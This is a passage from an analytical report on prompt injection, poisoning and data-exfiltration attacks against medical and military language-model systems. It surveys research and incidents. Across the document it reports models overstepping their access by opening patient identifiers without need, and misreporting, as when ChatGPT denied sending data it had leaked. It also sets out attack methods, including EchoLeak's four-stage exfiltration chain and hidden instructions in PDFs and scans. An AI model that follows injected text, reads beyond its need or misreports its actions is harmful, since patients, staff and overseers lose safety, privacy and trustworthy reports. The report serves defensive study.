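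For the most dangerous recommendations, the paper reports success in 33 of 36 dialogues (91.7%). However, it lists five scenarios at that level of harm, each with nine attacked dialogues, which makes 45. The paper's other results suggest that the figures for this level and the one below were swapped. Only Claude 3 Haiku resisted. Three of its six refusals were for thalidomide, at the highest level, and the other three appear to be for opioids against a cough, one level lower. The correct figures would then be 42 of 45 (93.3%) for the most dangerous recommendations and 33 of 36 for the level below, which hardly changes the conclusion.

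In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, this time adding the hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. These 15 runs show that the models were vulnerable, but give only a loose estimate of how often the attack succeeds. Even if the runs were independent, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate of just under 50%. The study predates the developers' newer flagship models.

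The attack is also less useful than the success rates suggest. An attacker who controls the patient's browser to this extent could usually rewrite the answer on her screen directly. Injection mainly saves the attacker work, because the model fits the false advice to the patient's story and defends it when she asks questions. The study is better evidence that models will endorse a fabricated source than that attackers have a new way to reach patients.

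### Attack success and clinical harm

A false document in a library could reach many patients without anyone tampering with their browsers. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tests this route as well as hostile text in the user's question. Of the benchmark's 9,697 cases, 1,226 are attacks. The rest are ordinary or ambiguous questions, some of which check whether a defence makes a model refuse too much. In the 644 direct attacks, the user's question contains the hostile text, which may claim a doctor's authority or demand a dose without warnings. In the 582 retrieved attacks, the text is in a document supplied with the question, such as a bogus guideline update.

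The researchers tested 13 open models, including general models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral families and medical models such as MedGemma and Meditron. All date from 2025 or earlier, and newer generations have replaced most of the general models. Each model's results come from a held-out set of 67 direct and 64 retrieved attacks. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, rated the severity of each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic).

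MPIB derives two measures from that scale. The attack success rate is the share of attacks whose answer scores 2 or more, meaning that it could at least mislead. The clinical harm event rate is the share whose answer scores 3 or more, meaning that it could cause serious harm:

clinical harm event rate = (attacks with severity ≥ 3) / (all attacks)

The two rates diverge when many answers score exactly 2, as happened when Qwen-2.5-32B was tested without any defence. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

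| Severity of the answer | Retrieved attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 26 | 14 |
| 2 | 37 | 7 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 46 |
| Total | 64 | 67 |
| Attack success rate | 38/64 = 59.4% | 53/67 = 79.1% |
| Clinical harm event rate | 1/64 = 1.6% | 46/67 = 68.7% |

The direct attacks look about a third worse than the retrieved ones in success rate, but more than 40 times worse in serious harm.

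The retrieved attacks more often made models misstate evidence than recommend something immediately dangerous. In one published example, a false editor's note led a small model to advise against using home visits and phone calls to help tuberculosis patients keep taking their medicine, even though a study in the same material had found that both helped. This advice is bad, but less dangerous than telling someone having a stroke to stay at home.

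The direct and retrieved attacks also covered different subjects. Emergencies were the subject of 600 of the 644 direct attacks and none of the retrieved ones, most of which concerned guidelines and research evidence. The benchmark therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from where the attacker put the text. A false retrieved guideline about strokes might do as much damage as a direct attack.

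A hospital that chose a defence by attack success rate alone could choose badly, because the number of successful attacks can rise while the number of seriously harmful answers falls. When the researchers used a filter to clean the documents retrieved for MedGemma-4B, successful attacks rose from 41 to 42 and seriously harmful answers fell from 14 to 12. Those changes are too small to prove that the filter works.

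The absolute rates are not very reliable. The judge's output was unreadable for 27% of all answers given under attack, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted each of these as the worst case. This cautious rule produces some of the highest rates. Meditron-7B has a clinical harm event rate of 98.5% under direct attack, yet the appendix figures imply that only 8 of its 67 answers received a readable score, of which 7 were serious. The rates also depend heavily on which model is the judge. Among readable scores for direct attacks, the main judge found serious harm in 50% to 88% of answers, depending on the model tested. A smaller Qwen model found it in 0% to 38%, and a Mixtral model found almost none. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the harm was serious, but their agreement with each other doesn't show that the automated judge was right.

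In July 2026, the researchers added GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a limited check. Neither gave a seriously harmful answer to a retrieved attack, though the harm rates under direct attack were 62.7% and 70.1%. The success rates for retrieved attacks were 40.6% and 54.7%, but these are doubtful because the judge's labels conflict. The judge classed 52 of GPT-5.5's 64 answers as refusals and scored 26 as misleading or worse, so at least 14 answers received both labels.

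In every retrieved attack, the researchers also gave the false document directly to the model. A real attacker would first have to get the document into the library and get the search to select it. Three ordinary search programs consistently returned the false document among their top three results, but each searched a pool of only ten documents per question.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

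Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiology practices, sometimes on a disc. Anyone who handles an image on the way can add text to it. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested how a model responds when the added text is an instruction to name the organ but describe it as healthy.

The researchers used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. In 594 attacks, they put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image sent just before it. Some versions used tiny type or dark grey text on black, which a person could easily overlook. A physician checked whether each answer missed the cancer.

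| Model, all tested in 2024 | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues define attack success as the difference between the miss rates with and without the attack, which is 67% for GPT-4o. The model missed the cancer in 89% of attacked images, but it would have missed some of those cancers without the attack. Comparisons with other studies need to account for which figure is used.

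Even before the attack, these models missed between 17% and 41% of cancers that the researchers had chosen for being conspicuous, so a hospital would have had little reason to rely on them. Because every image contained a cancer, the study can't show whether an attacker could make a model report one that isn't there.

The defences mostly failed. A second copy of the model, told to look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer, did not stop the attacks on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. A reminder to behave ethically cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three. Newer models have superseded all four and resist hostile text better. That resistance may extend to images, but this would need to be tested on scans.

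### Attackers who control the product

A patient who uses a medical chatbot also depends on whoever built it. Yang, Jin and colleagues used 200 summaries of hospital patients' notes to test two ways to corrupt such a chatbot, by changing its hidden instructions and by changing the model itself (*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, 2025).

In the prompt attack, an honest company supplies the model, but the attacker controls the system prompt of an application built on it. With a malicious prompt, GPT-4o recommended a COVID-19 vaccine to 6% of patients, down from 88%. It recommended a dangerous drug combination, ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, to 61% of patients, up from 1%, and an MRI scan to 94%, up from 30%.

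The paper calls this prompt injection, but it does not fit the definition used here because the attacker is the developer, whose instructions the model follows. Safety training did not stop the model from carrying out instructions that would harm patients. Yang and colleagues recommend letting users see every prompt, which would expose this attack.

In the fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains an existing model further on harmful answers and distributes the altered weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Reading the application's prompt would not expose the attack, because the prompt can be harmless. A copy of GPT-4o trained on 1,000 poisoned examples recommended the vaccine for 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% for a copy trained on clean examples. The poisoned copy recommended the dangerous drug combination for 60%, compared with 0.5% for the clean copy.

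Standard tests would not have revealed the tampering. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the copy trained on poisoned drug advice scored 80.2%, and the copy trained on clean advice scored 80.8%. Earlier, Han, Nebelung and colleagues had planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, without harming its performance on other biomedical tasks (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024).

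Yang and colleagues tried rewording the input before it reached the model. This reduced attack success on GPT-4o by an average of 33% for the prompt attack and 43% for the fine-tuning attack. It helped much less with Llama 3.3, and attackers could undo most of this benefit by including reworded prompts in their training data. A hospital can protect itself better by getting model weights only from a supplier it trusts and checking that nobody changed them in transit.

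Some of these results reflect the models' baseline behavior as well as the attacks. Without an attack, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama 2 70B for only 8%. Newer models have since replaced the study's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama models. Among the models tested, newer ones were no safer than older ones, and Llama 3.3 was easier to attack than the Llama 2 models.

### The Pentagon's exercise on military medicine

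In autumn 2024, the Pentagon tested language models for military medicine by red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its faults. More than 200 people took part, including clinical providers and health care analysts, according to the Defense Health Agency. They compared three popular models on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advisory chatbot. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*. The Pentagon did not name the models, which must be about two generations old.

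The exercise produced more than 800 findings. Officials described these only as potential vulnerabilities or biases, and the release quoted by DefenseScoop (2025) gives no more detail. A finding could be a dangerous dose, a summary that omits an allergy, or an answer that changes with the patient's sex. It does not necessarily mean that an attacker manipulated the model or that a doctor confirmed the output would cause harm.

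The number of findings can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody published how many attempts the participants made. If 200 people each made 20 attempts, 800 findings would mean a problem in 20% of attempts. If they each made 200, the figure would be 2%. Several people may also have reported the same fault, and the total combines three models and two quite different tasks. The participants were looking for failures, so even a proper rate would not apply to ordinary use.

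The 800 findings are more useful as test cases than as a total, because the Pentagon could run the same cases on every candidate model and compare the results. It planned to develop benchmark datasets from the exercise for evaluating future vendors, according to a press release quoted by Defense One.

### Defences built for medicine

Lee, Jang and Choi also tried several lightweight defences on the MPIB cases, including a stricter system prompt and a small model that filtered hostile text out of the user's question. None brought the rate of serious harm under direct attack below 50.7% for any of the 13 models. A combined defence reduced Meditron-70B's harm rate under retrieved attack from 53.1% to 37.5%, but doubled the share of ordinary questions the model wrongly refused, to 33.6%. In 14 cases, the filter made Llama 3.1 8B less safe because it deleted the patient's details and left the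 hostile instruction in place.

Some research systems have several agents discuss a medical case, imitating the way hospitals seek a second opinion on uncertain judgments. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested whether this discussion protects against a hostile passage in the patient's record, using two such systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, and 591 MedQA questions. The attacker did not know how the system worked and added one passage supporting a wrong answer. An attack succeeded if it changed the system's answer from the correct one to the attacker's.

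Discussion among agents did not reliably make attacks less successful. With Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 52.2% against a single model to 60.9% against MDAgents. A group can correct one member's mistake if the others have better information, but here every agent read the same false passage. In MDAgents teams running on Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in nearly two thirds with one.

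Six of the eight kinds of attack contained no instructions and used persuasion instead, such as a note claiming that a team of specialists favoured a certain treatment. By the test applied earlier to forged guidelines, this is deception rather than prompt injection, because the system still does its assigned task but trusts a false source. This distinction explains why existing defences did poorly. For MDAgents, the best defence stopped both kinds of attack that gave instructions, but the false specialist note still worked in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Meta's version of SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, reduced the attacks' overall success rate against MDAgents only from 60.9% to 54.7%, and it also cut accuracy on clean cases from 81.4% to 61.9%.

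Sakib and colleagues noticed that models often followed a false note while deciding a case but rejected the same note when asked to check it separately. Their defence uses this difference:

1. After the system has answered, a small model labels each sentence in the record as either a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
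3. Otherwise, the larger model compares every judgment with the patient's findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
4. Software removes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again.

For example, MDAgents received a false note that a newborn exposed to HIV needed only reassurance. The checking model rejected the note but kept a true statement that the mother's detectable viral load put the child at high risk. MDAgents then recommended the preventive drug zidovudine, as it had before the attack.

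Across the systems tested on MedQA, the defence reduced attack success to between 4% and 7%, while the best existing defence left it between 10% and 24%. Accuracy on clean cases fell by less than one point. The defence adds about $2 in costs per 1,000 records. The gain was smaller on MPIB's retrieved attacks, perhaps because free-text advice leaves more room for partial errors than a multiple-choice answer. For MDAgents with Qwen, the share of answers scored 2 or more fell from 26.5% to 14.1%.

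Attackers who adapt succeed much more often. When Sakib and colleagues let an attacker see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times, the attack succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it.

The defence also discards some correct advice. On the hardest exam questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. The checking model keeps only the judgments it can confirm, and it is least able to confirm them when a question is beyond its knowledge, which is when a doctor most needs a specialist's opinion.

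The defence does not filter out false findings. If someone alters a potassium result, the defence will treat the false value as evidence and may reject a correct recommendation that contradicts it. The experiments used exam questions and published benchmarks, which are much shorter and tidier than a real patient's chart.

### From unsafe answers to injured patients

None of these studies followed a patient. Four things have to happen before an attack on medical advice causes an injury, and their probabilities multiply:

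P(injury) = P(text reaches the model) × P(unsafe answer, if it does) × P(reader acts on the answer) × P(injury, if the reader acts)

The simulations measure the second probability. Suppose that hostile text reached one conversation in 10,000 and that one reader in ten acted on the unsafe answer. With a success rate of 94%, about nine people per million conversations would act on an unsafe answer. If the text reached one conversation in 100, about 940 would. The rates of exposure and of readers acting on the answer are invented, but the example shows that a hospital can't estimate harm to patients from the success rate alone.

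The most alarming recommendations may be less likely to hurt patients than advice they can follow on their own. A patient whom a chatbot advises to take thalidomide still needs someone to prescribe and dispense it, and a doctor or pharmacist would probably stop her, but she can buy red ginseng herself. In the JAMA Network Open study, the ginseng attacks succeeded in all 45 dialogues, and the advice persisted to the last turn in 41 of them. Advice to do nothing, such as to skip a vaccine or stay home with chest pain, is also easy to follow, and no pharmacist will see the mistake.

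Lee, Jun and colleagues list the absence of clinician oversight and the simulated setting among their study's limitations. Real patients could be more sceptical than a scripted one, or more trusting if the chatbot has been right for months. The experiments don't show which, because the scripts fixed the patient's questions in advance and ended before she acted.

Test designers also disagree about which inputs are realistic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such tests, applies labels such as "intentional misrepresentation" and "workflow violation" to some of them. Those are fair criticisms of a test meant to represent ordinary care. But an attacker misrepresents things on purpose, so a security test needs such inputs, and its designers should check whether an attacker could deliver them.

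Models can also give false advice without an attacker. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) describes research at Mount Sinai in which chatbots repeated or elaborated on false medical details in up to 83% of simulated cases. Cautionary prompts reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. An honest mistake in a referral letter could cause a model to give false advice much as a forged note does, and such mistakes are probably far more common than forgeries.

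An attacker can choose the most damaging error and repeat it, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake. One false guideline in a shared library could lead a model to give the same wrong dose to every patient who asks about a drug, and a second model that reads the same library may confirm that dose. The simulations count each dialogue separately, so they don't measure how many patients one document could reach before somebody noticed.

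## Attacks that reach patient records and military files

An attacker can use a system at the second degree of exposure to obtain data as well as to mislead the person reading its output. In a data-access hijack, the attacker makes the model read or send out data that the attacker is not authorized to see. The agent acts as a confused deputy, using its own access on the attacker's behalf.

### Three conditions for a leak

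An outside attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and has a channel through which data can leave. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily exploit an agent that combines all three.

Hidden lines could trick the hospital agent into sending out a patient's medication list. The agent meets all three conditions because it can search charts, read referral letters from outside clinics, and send messages.

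A headquarters agent could be exposed in the same way. Suppose a logistics officer gives it a supplier's delivery schedule as a PDF and asks it to compare the dates with the readiness reports of six units. Hidden lines in the PDF instruct the agent to find out which units lack spare parts, then open a web page whose address contains the answer. Whoever runs that website can read the answer in the server's log.

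Removing any one condition stops both leaks.

| Condition removed | Hospital agent | Headquarters agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It summarizes the letter without access to charts, so it has no medication list to send | It extracts the delivery dates without access to the readiness reports |
| Untrusted text | A clerk types the clinic's findings into a form, and the hidden lines never reach the agent | The officer enters the dates by hand, and the agent never reads the PDF |
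| Outward channel | It can only show a summary on the cardiologist's screen | It cannot open web pages or send email |

Each of these changes makes the agent less useful or gives somebody extra work. Closing the outward channel also does not remove the injection, so the hospital agent might still omit a drug from its summary, and the headquarters agent might still describe an unready unit as ready.

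It can be hard to tell whether an agent has an outward channel. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click. A person can also send the data out unknowingly. If the agent adds another patient's details to its summary and the cardiologist pastes that summary into her reply to the clinic, the data leaves the hospital without any tool call. The details also get out if the agent writes them into a chart that a patient can read through the portal. A hospital should therefore check who might later read anything the agent can write.

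The three conditions describe theft by an outsider. A receptionist who wants to read her neighbour's psychiatric notes doesn't need a channel for sending data out, because the answer appears on her own screen. She can also write the hostile text herself. To stop her, the hospital has to make the search tool apply her access rights instead of the agent's.

### Reading too much, showing the wrong user and sending data out

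People use the word "leak" for several different events. For example, a nurse might ask an agent for the stage of a patient's kidney disease. If the agent opens the patient's home address and passport number to answer, it has read too much, even if it never mentions them. If the answer includes an HIV result that the nurse's role does not entitle her to see, the agent has shown data to the wrong user. A third kind of leak occurs if the agent sends that result to an outside address.

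A remedy for one of these events may do nothing about the others. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes retrieval systems for defence and intelligence agencies that let analysts retrieve only the data their job function allows. This helps keep data from the wrong user, but it would not stop a hijacked agent from sending out files that the analyst is entitled to read.

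Patient data can also leak without any attack on a model, when people upload it to outside AI tools. Making a model resistant to prompt injection does not prevent this. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center began writing to patients after an employee uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The spreadsheet held information on more than 3,100 people, including their medications, according to CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach*. Loma Linda University Health in California had a similar accident in May, when someone on a research study uploaded a file with patients' record numbers and birth dates to an outside AI platform, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Loma Linda University Health reports AI platform data exposure*.

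### The study of silent access

Reading too much is the hardest of the three events to notice. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measures how often medical agents read too much and how often their answers reveal it.

The researchers generated records for 100 fictional patients. They replaced names, birth dates, addresses and other identifiers with canaries, invented values that a program could later search for in the agent's answers. Each agent had one tool that returned identifiers and two that returned clinical information and lab results without identifiers. The identifier tool's description said it was restricted to tasks that required a patient's identity.

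Four of the nine tasks, such as looking up a medical record number, required an identifier. The other five, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed only clinical data. An agent that opened the identifier tool for one of those five read data it did not need. If no canary then appeared in its answer, the researchers counted the trial as silent access.

They worded each clinical request in seven ways, which they call attack frames:

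- a plain request
- a claim to be a senior medical auditor
- a demand for output in the FHIR format
- a claim that the case was an emergency
- an order to ignore privacy rules
- an order to retrieve the full record first
- a false claim that all tool calls had been approved

They also varied the system prompt. One version pushed the agent to gather everything it could, as a worst case. Another had no privacy policy. A third told the agent not to open identifiers unless strictly necessary. The strictest version contained a full institutional policy modelled on HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which generally requires hospitals to limit the use of patient data to the minimum necessary.

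The table gives the results for the five clinical tasks, averaged over all seven wordings and every system prompt except the worst case. The GPT-5.5 figures are calculated from its published rates for each prompt.

| Model | Opened identifiers without need | Opened them and never revealed them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
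| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

These averages are a poor guide to ordinary use because they weight each wording equally, and few clinicians order an agent to ignore privacy rules. The first three models opened identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with the plain request and in 43% to 76% with the false claim of approval.

Written policy greatly reduced silent access but did not eliminate it. For the same three models, the rate fell from between 5.8% and 29.4% under the worst-case prompt to between 1.1% and 6.2% under the strictest policy. Part of that fall came from removing a prompt that encouraged the behaviour. All the remaining silent access occurred when the user tried to override the rules or claimed approval. In one such trial, a case of direct prompt injection, Qwen's reasoning described the tool as restricted by the policy but treated the user's instruction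 as overriding that restriction.

Checking only the answers would miss much of this unnecessary access. A good answer about kidney disease doesn't need a passport number, so it can look the same whether or not the agent opened one. In 10,500 trials, DeepSeek opened identifiers unnecessarily about 2,560 times. An auditor who searched every answer for them would have found about 1,470 of those cases and missed about 1,090. Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of the three models' unnecessary accesses did not show up in the answer. To find them, a hospital has to log each tool call and compare it with the task.

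Even if nobody sees the data, silent access puts the identifiers in the model's input, where a hostile document in the same conversation could make the model send them out. The identifiers may also pass through an outside provider's servers. Lee, Banerjee and Lee found no clear sign that opening identifiers made the clinical answers more complete for the three models that often did so.

They also tested a gate that checked each proposed tool call before it ran, using 5,188 calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the strictest policy. When DeepSeek checked its own calls, it allowed 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed none of the unnecessary calls and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors, but that was almost guaranteed because the rule used the researchers' own labels of which tasks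 needed identifiers. Both models also received the criterion behind those labels. Deciding what each request requires would be harder in a hospital where staff type free-form questions.

The study has other limits. Real clinical notes often contain names, so a hospital can't separate identifiers from clinical data as cleanly as the test did. The researchers decided which tasks needed identifiers without asking clinicians to check. HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard exempts treatment, so an unnecessary tool call may not violate it. At one policy level, Claude Opus 4.8 was so cautious that it failed to make 15.4% of the identifier lookups its tasks required. The most important limit is that every attack came from the user. Lee, Banerjee and Lee did not test hostile documents, so a model that did well here might still follow malicious instructions in a referral letter.

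### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw that let an attacker use a hostile document to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025, built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public information. It had four stages:

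1. The attacker emailed an employee. The message contained instructions for Copilot but read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about internal work. Retrieval added the email to the model's input alongside confidential material.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter that should have removed outside links did not recognize the format. The instructions also kept Copilot from mentioning the email.
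4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. A browser rule blocked unapproved websites, but the request went through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to open the email or click anything, and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. A phishing email could make Copilot search a user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the user then had to click the link.

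Two of the three safeguards that failed in EchoLeak, the link filter and the browser rule, were apparently deterministic. An attacker who finds a gap in such a check can use it every time. The browser rule would have worked if none of the approved services had fetched outside addresses for strangers.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. It published the advisory on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this was Microsoft's score and that the American vulnerability database gave the flaw 7.5.

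Microsoft has not fully described its fix. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and links of the kind used in the attack from outside content, and that customers can reportedly restrict its use of outside messages. Willison observed that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the channel through which data leaves. This stops the known attack, but the model can still follow instructions in an email, so an attacker who finds another channel can still extract data.

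Microsoft has since disclosed more flaws of this general type. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a 2026 advisory, describes another command injection that could let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another case from the same year. Microsoft states in both advisories that it has fully mitigated the problem, but neither gives enough detail to show how closely it resembled EchoLeak.

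A similar attack, ShadowLeak, would have been harder for a victim's employer to detect. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent for users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

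### What officers have warned of

Military concern about these models predates both flaws. In October 2023, Alvaro Velasquez, a program manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, called large language models "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend", according to The Washington Times (2023). Researchers he had funded had completely bypassed a model's safety guardrails.

*Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos* (Sternstein, late 2025) reports warnings from current and former officers that adversaries would use prompt injection to steal files or turn chatbots against their users. Liav Caspi, who served in the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, compared a successful injection to "having a spy in your ranks". He thought it was impossible to prevent every attack and advised organizations to limit what an AI assistant can access. Caspi co-founded a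 security company that had recently found a flaw in Copilot, so he knows the subject well but also has a commercial interest in it.

In the full Marine Corps Times article, Andre Slonopas, a Virginia Army National Guard member and former Army cyber officer, was more confident. He trusted the Army's defensive tools but worried about power plants and manufacturers. He described an exercise that September in which an AI attacker defeated human defenders even though they could watch its network traffic. The exercise tested how quickly an AI system could break into networks, so it doesn't show how well a military chatbot resists a hostile document.

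Slonopas uses Ask Sage, which the Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million. Ask Sage lets users restrict which Army data a commercial model can reach, and it isolates that data from prompts and outside sources. These measures address two of the three conditions for a leak: access to private data and exposure to untrusted text. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said his company had stopped every attack against it, but the article includes no independent confirmation.

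These warnings show what experienced people expect. None of them describes an adversary who has already taken military files this way.

### Models trained jointly by allies

Allies who want a shared language model may not want to share the documents needed to train it. In federated learning, each country trains a copy of the model on its own data and exchanges only the resulting weights. The group combines these into a new shared model and repeats the process. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, identify four risks in such an arrangement:

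- **Secret data leakage:** A hostile or compromised member questions the shared model repeatedly about, for example, missile locations. Experts check the answers, and the attacker uses the results to improve the next questions.
- **Free-riding:** A member benefits from the shared model but withholds its own valuable data.
- **System disruption:** A member introduces subtle errors, so that the model misjudges a certain theatre of operations or type of equipment.
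- **Misinformation:** A member adds fabricated material to its training data, and the false claims spread to every ally through the shared weights.

Lee, Park and colleagues present an analysis and did not train or attack a federated model, so they can't show how often any of this would work. Estimating the risk of secret data leakage would require measuring how much a model memorizes from one country's documents and how much of that survives when the group combines the weights.

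Most of the four risks that the paper calls prompt injection fall outside the definition used here. Free-riding needs no hostile text. Misinformation relies on corrupted training data, and disruption relies at least partly on corrupted weights. Secret data leakage is an unusual data-access hijack. The secrets are in the model's weights, so the attacker doesn't need a tool call or a way to send data out, and a member with its own copy can question it without its allies seeing. Access controls on files don't protect their contents once the model has learned them. It would be safest to train the shared model only on material that every member may see, and keep the rest in databases that check who is requesting it.

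Lee, Park and colleagues propose war games between attacking and defending models, supervised by military specialists and followed by continuous monitoring. They also suggest that models draft security policies for human experts to review, but they tested neither proposal.

### What isolated networks prevent

Armed forces keep their most sensitive data on networks with no connection to the public internet. This isolation is a strong defence against attacks like EchoLeak. Images on such a network cannot load from an attacker's server, and an agent cannot load a hostile web page from the internet. An outside attacker also gets no feedback for refining an attack.

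Isolating a military network does not keep out hidden instructions in captured documents, because analysts load those documents on purpose. Suppose an analyst asks a model on a classified network to summarize the contents of a captured laptop, and the laptop's owner has left a file on it with hidden instructions to ignore every mention of a certain bridge. If the model follows them, the commander receives a summary that omits the bridge, even though no data has left the network.

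Hostile text can also cause a model to move data within the network. An attacker might hide instructions for the model to search for informants' names and include them in its summary. The analyst who asked for the summary may be cleared to see those names, while the allied officers who receive it are not. Caspi described an injected model behind Ask Sage's restrictions as an insider confined to one room and unable to carry anything out. That description is fair as long as nobody shares the model's output beyond those restrictions.

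People with legitimate accounts pose a related problem. *‘Swarms of Killer Robots’* (2025), an interview article about military AI, warns that giving sensitive information to AI tools exposes it to foreign hackers and to insiders who want to leak it. Limiting retrieval by job function reduces what any one person can extract. In the article in The News International, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that giving a model too much data creates a security risk, while giving it too little makes it less effective.

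A software environment can also be less isolated than its designers intended. ChatGPT runs code in a container that was supposed to have no route to the internet. Researchers at Check Point found that the container could still send out domain-name lookups, the queries computers use to find a website's address, and that these could carry data. They uploaded a PDF of lab results with a patient's name, and a malicious prompt made ChatGPT pass information from it to their server. When they asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data to anyone, it said no. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*, OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February 2026. A physically separate military network is much harder to escape than a container on a shared server, but this case is a good reason to test for outward channels instead of relying on the design or the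 model's answers.

### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of patient records or military files by prompt injection. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports no public evidence of a campaign using ShadowLeak against victims. It is unknown whether anyone used the ChatGPT flaw outside Check Point's tests.

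In one well-publicized medical jailbreak, the security company Mindgard got Heidi, a note-taking tool used by 1,250 doctors and front-line staff in New Zealand's emergency departments, to rewrite its own instructions. Heidi then gave diagnoses and explained how a doctor could steal a patient's identity. Both Heidi's maker and Health New Zealand said the test revealed no patient data, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*.

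Cody (2026) wrote in September, in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, that the GenAI.mil rollout had not yet led to a catastrophic breach. As a critic of the rollout, Cody would have had every reason to mention one. A smaller theft might not have become public, because armed forces rarely announce what an adversary has taken.

The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. EchoLeak hid its source from the user, and ShadowLeak could bypass an employer's monitoring, so a victim of either might never have known. Hospitals do notify patients when they discover that data has gone to an AI tool, as Bayview and Loma Linda did over simple mistakes, so a detected theft would probably have become public. But many hospitals may not keep the logs of tool calls they would need to detect one.

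## When a clinician or commander approves a manipulated output

Army Cyber Command has a person check all of its AI agents' work, and Utah has a physician approve every prescription renewal that an AI system recommends. These checks protect against a manipulated model only if the reviewer notices the manipulation and rejects the output.

### What makes approval a real barrier

A reviewer is likely to reject a manipulated output if four conditions are met. She needs information that did not pass through the model, enough time to compare the output with it, and the authority to refuse without asking permission or suffering for it. She also needs to see the source of each claim, so that she can tell a dose in the hospital's own guideline from a dose in a stranger's letter.

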